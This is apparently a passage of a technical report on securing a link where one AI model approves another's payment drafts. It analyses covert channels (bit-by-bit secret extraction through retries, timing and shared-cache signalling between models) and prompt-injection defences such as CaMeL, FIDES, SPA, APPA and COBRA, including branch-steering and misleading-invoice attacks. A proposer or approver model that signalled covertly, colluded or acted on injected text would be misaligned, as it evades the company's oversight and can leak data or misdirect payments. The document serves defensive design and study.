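Software can also give yes-or-no answers that nobody designed as verdicts. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL, a defence against planted instructions in which one model writes code for a task and an interpreter runs the code under a security policy. The interpreter blocks code that would send confidential data to the wrong place. Whether it blocks a run can depend on that data, so seeing whether the run was blocked can reveal one bit of information about the data.

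Garby and colleagues regard a single bit of this kind as unremarkable. The noninterference theorem for their language, the LLMbda calculus, permits it. The theorem lets a secret affect whether a program finishes but not what a finished program returns.

CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again after a failure, and nothing tracks the information passing through that loop. An attacker who adapts each attempt to the last result can therefore extract the whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors what passes from one attempt to the next, but Garby and colleagues note that this gives no formal guarantee.

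Their own agent practises on invented data, where it can fail and retry, before writing the final code that runs on the real account. The company could similarly let the proposer rehearse with a copy of the approver that holds made-up balances, and send only the final draft to the real approver.

Birgisson and Sabelfeld (2011), in *Multi-run security*, tested how quickly repeated runs of a program can leak a secret. Their program either finished or hung, depending on the secret and on an input the attacker chose. Jif, a tool that checks programs for leaks, accepted the program. By running it repeatedly with different inputs, they extracted about one bit per second on a modest desktop computer, fast enough to obtain a credit card number within a minute.

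Their solution is a check that rejects any program in which a condition combining the secret with the attacker's input decides whether the program finishes. They prove that a program that passes leaks at most one bit, however often the attacker runs it. By the same logic, an approver that reported only whether the account was frozen, whatever the draft said, would reveal one bit in total. An approver that checks the balance can't meet this requirement, because it compares the secret with an amount the proposer chose.

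### Setting a verdict budget

If the company can't restrict the questions in this way, it has to limit the number of answers. The limit should cover the whole life of the link, because bits from different days add up. At 200 drafts a day, an approver could send 50,000 bits in a year of 250 working days, enough to encode 2,500 salaries at 20 bits each.

A lifetime limit of 20 verdicts would protect a 64-bit key well, but it would leave the company unable to pay its bills. The company could make the 20 verdicts last longer by sending routine drafts to a separate approver that sees only a published list of payees. Only the remaining drafts would go to the approver with the confidential data, and the rule for choosing them mustn't depend on that data. The cutoff should also come after a fixed number of verdicts, because a cutoff that depended on the balance would reveal information about it.

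Every answer has to count against the information budget, including answers to repeated, withdrawn and malformed drafts. If several copies of the proposer can exchange information, their verdicts count against the same budget. A link that also reports timeouts has three possible answers, so each answer uses 1.58 bits of the budget, whichever one it gives.

The company should also avoid using the same secret in more than one session, because a proposer or accomplice that keeps notes can continue the search where it left off. Replacing an access key before each session makes whatever the proposer learned about the old key useless. For data the company can't replace, such as its payroll, the count has to carry over from one session to the next.

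## Measuring and limiting the timing of verdicts

The limit of one bit per verdict holds only if the proposer learns nothing from when each verdict arrives. The company's small program ensures this by releasing verdicts at fixed times. Without it, an approver that can answer after either one second or two has four possible signals: a quick yes, a slow yes, a quick no and a slow no. One draft can then bring back two bits, one of them from the delay. If the approver can wait any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, the delay alone can carry log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits.

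Long delays lower the number of bits sent per second, though. An approver that used all 60 delays equally often would send 6.9 bits per draft, counting the yes or no, but would wait 30.5 seconds on average, so it would send only about 0.23 bits per second. If it always answered after one second, it could send one bit per second. Millen also distinguished bits per trial from bits per second. The company should worry about bits per verdict if the number of drafts is limited, and about bits per second if the link runs all day without such a limit.

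### Counting the messages that fit into a given time

Shannon's method finds the rate by counting how many different messages fit into a given time. A tick is the smallest difference in arrival time that the proposer can reliably detect. Suppose first that the approver's only possible response to a draft is to acknowledge it after one or two ticks, and that the proposer then submits the next draft immediately.

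Let N(t) be the number of different sequences of delays that last exactly t ticks. Each sequence starts either with a one-tick delay, which leaves t − 1 ticks to fill, or with a two-tick delay, which leaves t − 2. So

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

The number of possible sequences of each length is a Fibonacci number. There are 89 sequences that last ten ticks, enough to carry about 6.5 bits, or 0.65 bit per tick. Over 100 ticks, the rate is 0.69 bit per tick.

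If N(t) grows like x^t in the long run, the equation becomes x² = x + 1, whose larger root is about 1.618, the golden ratio. The capacity is log₂ x, or about 0.69 bit per tick, even though every acknowledgement has the same content.

The same method works for any set of signals without noise. We add up x^(−duration) over all the signals, set the sum equal to 1, and take the logarithm of the largest root.

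| What the approver can do | Equation | Largest root | Bits per tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge after 1 or 2 ticks | x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1 | 1.618 | 0.69 |
| Say yes or no after exactly 1 tick | 2x⁻¹ = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Say yes or no after 1 or 2 ticks | 2x⁻¹ + 2x⁻² = 1 | 2.732 | 1.45 |
| Say yes or no after any whole number of ticks | 2x⁻¹ + 2x⁻² + … = 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Say yes or no after exactly 2 ticks | 2x⁻² = 1 | 1.414 | 0.5 |

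In the third row, the approver conveys the most information per tick if it answers after one tick about 73% of the time. Each verdict then carries 1.84 bits on average, of which 0.84 comes from the delay. In the fourth row, the proposer sees a yes, a no or nothing at every tick, so each tick can carry log₂ 3 bits. A fixed two-tick schedule cuts the rate from 1.45 to 0.5 bits per tick because only the verdict itself still carries information.

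The table assumes that the shortest answer takes one tick. A language model usually takes much longer to answer than the smallest delay another program can detect. If the approver takes at least a second and the proposer can detect differences of 10 milliseconds, the same method gives about 5.7 bits per second. The yes-or-no answers alone would give at most one bit per second.

### Two channels in Secure Xenix

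The time a signal takes may also depend on the signal before it. Millen published a method for such cases in 1989, and Gligor applies it to two channels in Secure Xenix, using times from an IBM PS/2 Model 80.

The first channel is the inode table, in which Unix keeps a record of each file in use. It works like the table of open files: a full table means 1, and a table with space means 0. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds, closing one takes 0.2, and each bit needs two switches between the processes at 3 milliseconds each. The analyst lists the operations that each bit requires in each state and adds up their times:

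| Table before the signal | To send a 0 | To send a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 18.4 ms | 18.0 ms |
| Not full | 18.2 ms | 30.0 ms |

Sending a 1 takes longest when the table has space, because the sender has to open a file before the receiver tries. Write F(t) for the number of messages of length t that start with a full table, and S(t) for those that start with space. Then

F(t) = F(t − 18) + S(t − 18.4)
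S(t) = S(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30).

If both grow like x^t, these equations have a solution only when (1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−48.4. The largest root is about 1.0336, which gives 0.04763 bit per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second.

Gligor compares this with an informal formula that assumes equal numbers of zeros and ones. The four times in the table average 21.15 milliseconds, so the formula gives 47.28 bits per second. The two results are close because three of the four times are almost the same.

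The second channel uses an upgraded directory, which has a higher secrecy level than the directory that contains it. The receiver tries to delete the upgraded directory and fails if the sender has put a file in it. For this channel, Gligor gives 0.512 bits per second by Millen's method and 0.572 by the informal formula.

At least one of those figures must be wrong. The capacity can't be lower than the rate of a particular code, and a code with equal numbers of zeros and ones reaches 0.572. Gligor appears to use 3.02 seconds for a failed deletion and 0.18 for a successful one. With those times, Millen's equation gives about 0.74 bit per second. A 0 takes less than half a second to send and a 1 takes about three seconds, so the sender can transmit more information per second by using more zeros than ones. The channel is slow by any of these figures, but the informal formula would understate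 its capacity by almost a quarter.

Gligor's measurement rules would also suit the company. The analyst times the fastest operations that a real signalling scheme could use, with only the sender and receiver running, and ignores the time needed to keep them synchronized. Other programs can cut a channel's rate by up to 75%, but the analyst can't assume they will be running. So the company should time its approver on an idle server with the shortest prompt it might receive. Average response times on working days would give too low a capacity.

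### The Pump

The closest precedent for an approval-only link comes from the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL). The military often needs to send data from a less secret system, called Low, to a more secret one, called High, without letting anything flow back. But Low needs an acknowledgement for each message to determine when to resend one.

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) illustrates the difficulty with a payroll example. A Low program asks a High program to pay an employee, waits for confirmation, and then resets the employee's weekly hours to zero. The High program could leak salary data by varying how long it takes to confirm. Other researchers had proposed a filter that answers Low immediately and blocks the real confirmation. Low may then reset the hours before High has read them, so the system has to keep old versions of the record. It can't keep them forever, and if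 the payment request gets lost, Low still resets the hours because the filter has already confirmed the request.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed putting a trusted device, the Pump, between the two systems. The Pump stores each message from Low in a buffer, acknowledges it, and delivers it to High separately. It never passes on anything High writes. As long as the buffer has space, Low's acknowledgement doesn't have to wait for High.

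A malicious program on High can get around the buffer by refusing messages until the buffer is full. After that, the Pump can accept a new message only when High removes an old one, so High controls when Low receives each acknowledgement. If High can cause delays of θ or 2θ, the capacity is again the golden-ratio figure, 0.69/θ. If High can also use longer multiples of θ, the capacity rises towards 1/θ. Kang and Moskowitz take 1/O as their worst case, where O is the fixed time for a message and its acknowledgement. This worst case assumes that High can vary the delay only in steps at least as long as O. With finer steps, the capacity could be higher, as in the example with 10-millisecond differences.

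Their defence is to add a random delay to each acknowledgement. The Pump keeps a moving average, H, of how long High took to accept its last m messages, and chooses the average random delay, A, so that Low waits about as long as High does:

A = H − O − f·w,

where f is the chance that the buffer is full and w is the average wait when it is. If Low received acknowledgements much faster than this, the buffer would fill up and High could signal again. If Low received them much more slowly, both systems would sit idle.

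The individual delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If there were a maximum, High could easily signal to Low by exceeding it, because any longer delay could only have come from High.

The moving average also slows signalling. To send one clear signal, High first has to accept m messages quickly to bring the average down. It then has to pause for about mθ so that Low can refill the buffer before it sends the signal. The cycle takes at least (2m + 1)θ. From this and a similar attack, Kang and Moskowitz derive a worst-case bound of 1/(nO), where n is the number of messages the buffer holds. If O is 10 milliseconds and n is 100, the bound falls from 100 bits per second to one.

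The argument for this bound has a gap, because High could also signal by changing the moving average itself without ever filling the buffer. Kang and Moskowitz found that case too complicated to analyse fully, but judged that the same bound would hold.

They also wrote that the Pump barely reduces performance when nobody is trying to signal. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) disagrees, because the delays slow down honest users. Both can be right, since the effect depends on the length of the transfer. Over a long transfer, Low can't send messages faster than High accepts them anyway. But a short burst of messages into an empty buffer would take longer than if the Pump acknowledged each one as soon as it had stored it.

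The NRL completed a hardware version in January 2004. *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck) reports that about 60 were in use at US defence facilities and that each cost Defense Department customers about $3,000. The device has separate processors for the Low and High sides, and its confidentiality doesn't depend on the software that connects it to either system.

The company can't copy this design unchanged. The Pump can acknowledge a message that High hasn't read, because the acknowledgement only means the message is safely stored. A verdict on a payment has to wait until the approver has read the draft. Buffering drafts therefore doesn't hide how long the approver takes, but the company's software can hide it by delaying finished verdicts.

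### The Pump's rivals

At a 1997 security symposium, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (1997), in *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, compared the Pump with the alternatives:

| Design | What Low gets back | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blind write-up | Nothing | Lost messages go unnoticed |
| Acknowledgement filter | High's acknowledgements | High controls their timing |
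| Store-and-forward | Acknowledgements from a buffer | Large covert channel once the buffer fills |
| Pump | Randomly delayed acknowledgements | Very hard to analyse |
| Upwards Channel | Nothing, but a buffer absorbs bursts | Unreliable unless data rates are set precisely |

Their own design, the Quantized Pump, starts from the amount of leakage the operator will accept. A trusted process on the High side sends only one bit every T seconds to a trusted process on the Low side. The Low side uses that bit to decide whether to raise or lower the rate at which it accepts data. The covert channel therefore can't exceed 1/T bits per second, however High behaves. If T is ten seconds, the limit is 0.1 bit per second.

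The drawback is that the Low side reacts slowly. If High stops reading, the buffer has to hold all the data that arrives while the rate comes down one step at a time. Ogurtsov and colleagues describe three versions, which differ in how sharply they cut the rate. The buffer sizes below come from their formulas, for a top rate of one megabyte per second, upward steps of 10 kilobytes per second and one bit every ten seconds.

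| How the rate falls | Largest buffer needed | Throughput compared with store-and-forward |
|---|---|---|
| By the same step each time | 505 MB | 100% |
| By twice the previous cut | About 57 MB | 90% |
| Straight to zero | 10 MB | 45% |

All three have the same limit on leakage, so the operator chooses only between memory and speed. The Quantized Pump is also a better model for an approval-only link than the original Pump. If the company releases exactly one yes or no every T seconds, the verdicts and their timing together can leak at most 1/T bits per second, which can be established without analysing a random delay.

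### What a capacity of zero allows

Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2010) later analysed the original Pump more rigorously in *Directed information and the NRL network pump*. They treated it as a communication system with feedback and derived the first upper bound of this kind for certain situations. The bound uses directed information, which measures how much one sequence of events reveals about another when each event can depend only on the past. This measure suits the Pump because High's earlier behaviour affects the delays that Low sees later.

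*Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump in Mitigating Covert Timing Channels* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2012) added a scheme for sending information through the Pump. If the random delay has a maximum, the scheme can send reliably at a rate above zero for as long as the Pump runs. If the delay has no maximum, the scheme can deliver only a finite number of bits, so its long-run rate is zero. Kang and Moskowitz had conceded that a working Pump would need some maximum, perhaps a very large one, so that Low doesn't wait forever. The scheme could therefore keep sending information through a real Pump.

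Even a channel with zero capacity may not be safe. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a noiseless channel whose first bit takes one tick to send, its second two ticks, its third four, and so on. Its capacity is zero because n bits take 2^n − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls toward zero as the message gets longer. Yet the first four bits take just 15 ticks. If a tick is a millisecond, the 20 bits needed for the company's balance would take about 17 and a half minutes, and 30 bits would take about 12 days.

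Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose adding a "small message criterion", which specifies how many bits may leak, in how much time, and with what accuracy. For example, the company might decide that nobody should be able to learn 20 bits about its balance within a month with more than 1% accuracy. The company couldn't check this limit from capacity alone, because capacity describes only what happens over very long messages.

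### What each remedy costs on an approval-only link

The simplest remedy is the company's own, a fixed release time for each draft, with an automatic "reject" if the approver hasn't finished by then. An approver that is late on purpose then achieves no more than it could by rejecting the draft. Suppose the approver usually takes three seconds but takes more than 20 on one draft in a thousand. With a 20-second release time, a typical draft waits about 17 seconds longer than necessary, and one in a thousand is rejected only because the approver was slow.

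The extra delay hardly matters for paying bills, which could wait an hour. It would matter more for a coding agent that has to stop for each review. In the Codex snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, so an extra 17 seconds per review would add 3.4 hours of waiting.

One compromise is to release each verdict at the end of the two-tick period in which it becomes ready. The approver can still send information by choosing which period to finish in. With no limit on how long it may take, the capacity is half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bit per tick, compared with 0.5 on the strict schedule.

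For channels that depend on errors, such as a full table, Gligor recommends adding a delay only before the system returns an error. This rarely slows honest programs, because errors are rare. Rejections are also rare on many approval-only links. If an approval takes one tick and a rejection takes ten, the capacity falls from 1 bit per tick to about 0.26. With one rejection in a hundred, honest drafts take only 9% longer on average. But each verdict can still carry a full bit, so the delay slows the leak without helping a company whose concern is the total number of verdicts.

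Random delays suit the Pump better than the company. The Pump has to keep a fast stream of data moving at whatever speed High can handle, so a fixed schedule would waste capacity. An approval-only link that handles 200 drafts a day has enough time to hold each verdict until a fixed release time, which removes all the information in the delay.

The company could also try to make it harder for the proposer to measure time. A method called fuzzy time gives programs a clock whose relation to real time varies at random. Gligor reports that the method slowed a VAX computer by only 5 to 6%. But it works only if the program has no better clock. A proposer that can call an outside web service may be able to read the time there, and one that can run a second process may be able to use that process's progress as a clock.

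### Timing between two models on the same server

Fixed release times hide when the approver finishes, but they don't stop the proposer from measuring how long its own work takes. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, studied two users who take turns on one server. The Low user's job takes one unit of time if High has submitted nothing and two units if High has submitted a job. High can therefore signal to Low without sending it anything. The same can happen between two models that share an accelerator chip.

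Other High users add noise. When High stays idle in order to send a 0, someone else's job may cause the same delay as a 1. Moskowitz and colleagues show that the capacity is the logarithm of the root of a three-term equation. For delays of one and two units, that equation can be written as

x² − kx − 1 = 0, with k = p·q^(q/p),

where q is the chance that another job interferes and p is 1 − q.

| Chance of interference | Capacity in bits per unit of time |
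|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.03 |

So a busy server reduces the channel's capacity, but even very heavy traffic doesn't close it. If the unit is 100 milliseconds, the last row works out to about 0.28 bit per second, or roughly 1,000 bits per hour.

Moskowitz and colleagues also describe a network of three computers that pass a token around a ring. Only the computer with the token may send. The policy allows the medium-secrecy computer to send a message to the high-secrecy one, but doing so doubles the time before the token returns to the low-secrecy computer. The medium-secrecy computer can therefore signal to the low-secrecy one by choosing whether to send. The approver might similarly signal to the proposer by writing to an audit service that it is allowed to use, since the proposer might notice that its own requests had become slower.

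One solution is to let components use shared hardware only at different times. Gligor describes a scheduler that runs programs together only if they have the same secrecy level. How much processing capacity this wastes depends on the mix of work. If every waiting program has a different level, all but one of the processors are idle.

Programs that take turns on a processor can still leak information if one leaves traces for the next. Researchers have developed a mechanism called time protection to address this on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. At each switch between programs, the kernel clears whatever processor state it can, such as small caches. It divides larger caches between the programs in advance. It also waits until a fixed time before starting the next program, because the time needed for clearing could otherwise reveal what the last one did.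 State that the hardware provides no way to clear or divide can still leak information.

A server for language models has some further sources of delay, and a fixed release time hides only some of them.

| Source of the delay | What the proposer would time | When it exists between the two models | Hidden by a fixed release time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the approver's reasoning | The verdict | Whenever the length can vary | Yes |
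| Speculative decoding | The verdict | If the approver's server uses it | Yes |
| Shared accelerator | Its own model calls | If their work competes for the same chip | No |
| Shared prompt cache | The first token of its own reply | If both can send the same opening | No |
| Network packets | The approver's traffic | If the proposer can observe that traffic | No |

Speculative decoding speeds up a model by having a method that uses less compute guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks together. Predictable text comes out faster, so someone who watches a reply arrive piece by piece may learn something about the text from the timing. The proposer sees only a finished verdict, so it can learn at most how long the approver took in total. An approver could signal through that total just as well by varying how much it writes.

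The prompt cache is a more serious problem because the proposer can test it directly with its own requests, as the 2025 audit of providers did. Controlling the approver's replies would not stop this, so the company would have to give the models separate caches, or turn caching off and accept slower and more expensive calls.

Whether the proposer can see packet timing depends on where it runs. Encryption hides the words in a streamed reply but not the size or timing of each packet. A proposer that can only call the approver through the company's software doesn't see those packets. One with administrator access to the same machine might see them, including packets that carry any reasoning the approver streams to a log.

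To check for any remaining timing leak, the company can make the approver busy or idle at random and have a program guess which it was from the proposer's timings alone. If the guesses are right 51% of the time, each trial reveals about 0.0003 bit. At ten trials per second, this is about 250 bits per day, enough for a dozen 20-bit balances. Distinguishing 51% from pure chance with reasonable confidence takes roughly 10,000 trials, so a test with a few hundred would probably fail to detect the leak.

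## Manipulating the approver through the proposals it reads

Fixed release times and a limit on the number of verdicts restrict what the approver can tell the proposer, but not what the proposer can tell the approver. If the approver reads free text, that text can mislead it. Suppose an invoice falsely states that a manager has already agreed to the payment, and the approver believes it. The approver then wrongly approves the payment, even though the link returns only one bit, on schedule.

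Manipulating the approver is a failure of integrity, and limiting the size of its answers does not prevent it. If a stranger's text persuaded the approver to approve everything, its verdicts would be completely predictable. They would leak no information about the company's accounts, but they would also offer no protection against fraud.

The verdict is V(x, a), where x is the payment and the facts that bear on it, and a is any other text an outsider has added. The company wants V(x, a) = V(x, a′) for every a and a′. This requirement is noninterference applied to integrity, and an approver limited to two possible answers can violate it as easily as one that writes free text.

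Limiting the number of attempts helps. If a misleading draft gets past the approver 1% of the time, an attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^200), but about a 5% chance in five.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* measured how badly a model can judge text that its adversary controls. It tested agents that hold private records and decide whether to disclose them. One defence gave the agent a strict procedure for checking identity and consent. Against this defence, earlier attacks had extracted 1.9–3.0% of the protected items, but three new ones extracted 43.8–75.6%. The new attacks used no planted instructions. They succeeded because the model itself decided whether the procedure applied, and it often failed to recognise when it did.

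### The dual-model pattern

One response is to keep untrusted text away from any model that can act on it. In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a planner reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads emails, web pages or invoices. A quarantined model reads those but can't use any tools. The software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name.

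*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of summarising email. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the software shows it to the user without the planner reading it. An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary but can't make the planner send money.

The drawback is that the planner can't respond to anything in the text. An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, would have to guess what the bug report says. This limitation affects tasks that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls data dependent, meaning that the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the data contain. An example is creating a calendar event only if one of the user's latest three emails asks for a meeting. Forwarding those three emails is data independent,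 because the same sequence of tool calls completes the task whatever the emails contain.

For the calendar task, the planner needs at least one bit from the emails, which an approval-only link can provide. The planner submits the emails without reading them, and the quarantined model acts as the approver and returns yes or no.

### How FIDES decides what to trust

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that makes such answers part of a formal policy. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result.

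The planner's context takes on the labels of everything the planner has read. Before each tool call, the software can check two rules. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. A message may go only to people entitled to read its contents. If the planner read a single email from a stranger, the first rule would block all later payments.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. When part of a tool's result would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential, the software stores that part in a variable. The planner can still read the rest, and can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

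When the planner needs information about a variable's contents, it sends a question to an isolated model and specifies the format of the answer. The software enforces this format through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would violate the format. If the planner specifies a Boolean, the model can output only true or false.

FIDES then adds the answer's type to its label. It orders types by how much information they can carry:

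bool ⊑ enumeration ⊑ string.

Unlike the other two, a string has no fixed limit. A policy may therefore allow an action based on an untrusted Boolean but refuse one based on an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues justify this by saying that the influence of untrusted information is "limited to 1 bit".

In the calendar task, the planner fetches the emails as variables, asks whether any requests a meeting, and reads the answer. If the answer is yes, it has the isolated model extract the details into another variable, which it passes unread to the calendar tool. The planner receives only one bit, which limits the sender's influence over whether it creates an event. The sender has more influence over the event's contents, because the email supplies the date, time and participants.

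### What the FIDES tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Some of the data in these accounts contain planted instructions. The table gives results with GPT-4o. The completion rates were measured without attacks and are unweighted averages over the four types of account.

| Planner | Successful attacks with policy checks off, relative to the basic planner | Successful attacks with checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
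|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, reads everything | 100% | 0% | 84% | 42% |
| Stores results in variables and can't open them | 0% | 0% | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 14% | 0% | 61% | 50% |

The attack figures exclude cases that Costa and colleagues reviewed by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored. With policy checks off, some attacks still succeeded against FIDES because the planner could open an untrusted variable and then act on its contents. Hiding data also reduced task completion. Even without policy checks, FIDES's completion rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the basic planner's, although the paper's introduction puts the loss at 6.3%.

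The zero in the FIDES row is no evidence that one-bit answers are safe. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without constrained decoding, which they considered unnecessary for most of the tasks, and Garby and colleagues point out that the evaluation never used the exception for small answers. That exception might matter most for work like the company's, because 43.8% of the banking tasks were data dependent, the highest share of the four settings.

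### What one bit leaves to the attacker

A Boolean can't contain an instruction, so the planner can safely read it. Jacob and colleagues also rely on this, letting the quarantined model return only whole numbers, decimals, Booleans and choices from a fixed list. They exclude attacks that mislead the model with false information, arguing that these don't change the agent's task, but such attacks may be the main threat to an approver.

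Compare two questions that a planner might ask about an email:

- "Does this email ask for a meeting?" If the sender can force a false yes, the user gets an unwanted calendar entry and deletes it.
- "Has this supplier moved to a new bank account?" If a yes causes the agent to update the account and pay the outstanding invoice, a sender who can force a false yes receives the money.

Both answers are untrusted Booleans, so FIDES gives them the same label if the emails have the same confidentiality. A policy that accepts Booleans because of their type would allow both actions. The company would need a separate rule for each action, based on what happens if the answer is wrong.

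*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested this weakness directly in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a complete plan before the agent sees any untrusted content, with branches for what might appear on the screen. A quarantined model then reports what it sees, and its report determines which branch the agent follows. The agent can't take an action outside the plan, but in an attack called branch steering, a false report can send it down a branch that suits the attacker.

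In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that these attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against this design and 90.5% of the time against an agent with no separation. The difference is two of the 74 attack configurations, so writing the plan in advance gave almost no protection.

Their own system, COBRA, reduced the success rate to 0% and kept 97% of the usefulness on tasks without attacks. Before the agent sees any untrusted data, the planner attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send. COBRA doesn't verify that the report used to select the branch is true. In the payments example, a false report could still trigger a payment, but the branch might allow payment only to the account already on file.

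This protection depends on how accurate and detailed the planner's limits are. Zingrillo and colleagues compared the planner's limits with hand-written ones in 30 cases and found that the planner's gave the right results in 28. In one of the other two, they allowed an operation that the user hadn't authorised. On another benchmark, limits that named only the permitted sites stopped none of the attacks that misused a permitted site, while limits that also named the permitted operations stopped all of them except those that depended on the meaning of free text.

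### Who controls the decision to trust a bit

Research on information flow suggests asking who controls the decision to release or trust bits, which is a better test than counting them. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers introduced in 2001, requires that an attacker can't influence which secrets a system releases. The search for the company's balance fails this test because an untrusted proposer chose each amount to narrow the range. The same number of answers could have passed if finance staff had fixed the amounts in advance.

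In 2017, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden proposed nonmalleable information flow, which adds a matching condition for integrity, called transparent endorsement. Endorsement means treating untrusted data as trusted. Roughly, the condition prevents an attacker from getting a system to endorse data that the attacker couldn't read. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a bidder shouldn't be able to submit "the highest rival bid plus one euro". Likewise, the company shouldn't accept an invoice for "whatever is left in the account", because the supplier can't see that figure. Paying it would empty the account and reveal the balance.

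Costa and colleagues note that a policy that uses their rule for serious actions without the confidentiality rule provides a form of robust declassification. Confidential data can then leave only if a trusted context requested it, so the release is presumably intentional. The exception for Booleans weakens this protection, because a stranger can influence whether the release happens if their email can determine a bit that the policy accepts as trusted.

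Endorsements can also build on each other. Suppose the company trusts the answer to "Is this email from our supplier?" and, if the answer is yes, also trusts the account number in the email. A one-bit answer then lets a whole account number through. Garby and colleagues propose marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse anything that already has the mark. They haven't yet precisely defined the property they want this to guarantee.

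They also show that banking agents can't rely on small answers alone, because paying a bill requires an account number and an amount, and neither can be chosen from a short list. When they removed endorsement from their own agent, it completed 62.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with one of the models, down from 75%. With endorsement, attacks succeeded in about 0.15% of runs.

All of those successes involved one task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill it describes. An attacker who controls the file then controls the payment. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers put this case outside their threat model, and argue that it shows a limit of information-flow defences in general. The company does the same task routinely when it pays whatever its incoming invoices describe.

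### The shape of an answer and its meaning

Three other systems handle a short answer from untrusted text differently from FIDES. CaMeL (2025), whose retry loop could leak one bit per attempt, records where each value came from and who may read it. Each tool has its own policy, so the policy for a payment tool could require the account number to come from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang (2026) observe in *SPA* that such policies can express more than simple labels, but that the guarantee then depends on someone writing each policy correctly. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, policy checks reduced its completion rate from 66.7% to 37.5%.

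SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, treats even a short answer as untrusted if it comes from untrusted data. If the quarantined model reads a stranger's invoice and returns "yes", every step in either branch of a condition that tests that answer is also untrusted. SPA checks the whole plan before running any tool, and rejects it if an untrusted step would make a payment that requires trusted input.

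On AgentDojo, these checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to 0.0% and completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. More than half of the runs stopped because the plan failed the checks. Girrens and Wang used one small model and one standard attack that rarely worked even without the checks, so their results are better evidence of how much the checks reduce task completion than of how well they stop attacks.

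*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) separates the form of an answer from its meaning. In its system, an agent can open a temporary branch to read untrusted text. The agent first fixes the form of the result, which may include Booleans, bounded whole numbers and choices from a closed list, but no free text. When the branch finishes, the software checks that the result has this form and discards the branch's conversation.

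Kravchenko and colleagues stress that this check doesn't establish that the answer is true, because a misled branch can return a false value in the correct form. The value stays untrusted unless whoever deploys the system has explicitly decided to trust it. That decision becomes part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. The check also doesn't make a secret safe to release, since even a Boolean can leak one bit.

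| System | How it treats a yes drawn from a stranger's invoice | Can the yes trigger a payment? |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Untrusted, with the type Boolean | Yes, if the policy accepts untrusted Booleans |
| CaMeL | Keeps a record of its source | Yes, if the payment tool's policy allows that source |
| SPA | Untrusted, along with every step that depends on it | No, if payments require trusted input |
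| APPA | Correct in form but untrusted by default | Yes, if the deployer has chosen to trust it |
| COBRA | Selects a branch of the plan | Yes, within that branch's limits |

APPA also has a stricter kind of approval for calls that the policy would otherwise block. A rule, a person or a model can approve one exact call, including all its arguments, and the approval works only once, so the company's proposer couldn't get approval for one payment and then make another. A model approver can still make mistakes, but only within limits the deployer has set.

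In tests on two benchmarks, APPA completed 64.2–91% of tasks with no successful attacks, while attacks on two versions of FIDES succeeded up to 35% of the time. Kravchenko and colleagues set up those versions themselves, and their policies left out several restrictions that one of the benchmarks tests, such as exact recipients. The comparison therefore reflects the particular policies used more than the merits of the two designs.

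### Narrowing what the approver reads

The company can also limit what reaches the approver. The strictest option is a fixed menu, such as the one with 500 possible drafts. An outsider then can't add a new account or write anything for the approver to read, but may still influence which of the 500 drafts the proposer chooses. However, a new supplier, or one with an unusual bill, has to wait until staff change the menu.

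Jacob and colleagues use a menu in their agent for fixing bugs. A planner writes three repair plans without reading the bug report. A quarantined judge that has read the report picks one plan and returns only its number. A misleading report can influence the choice but can't add a fourth plan. It can still affect all three plans indirectly, because the planner works from a list of suspicious files and line numbers that another quarantined model drew from the report.

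Structured fields are less restrictive. The proposer could submit a supplier number, an amount, a date and an order number, with no reference line. Each field needs a size limit, because a whole number of unlimited length can encode any text. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists but put no general limit on whole numbers, whereas APPA rejects unbounded numbers.

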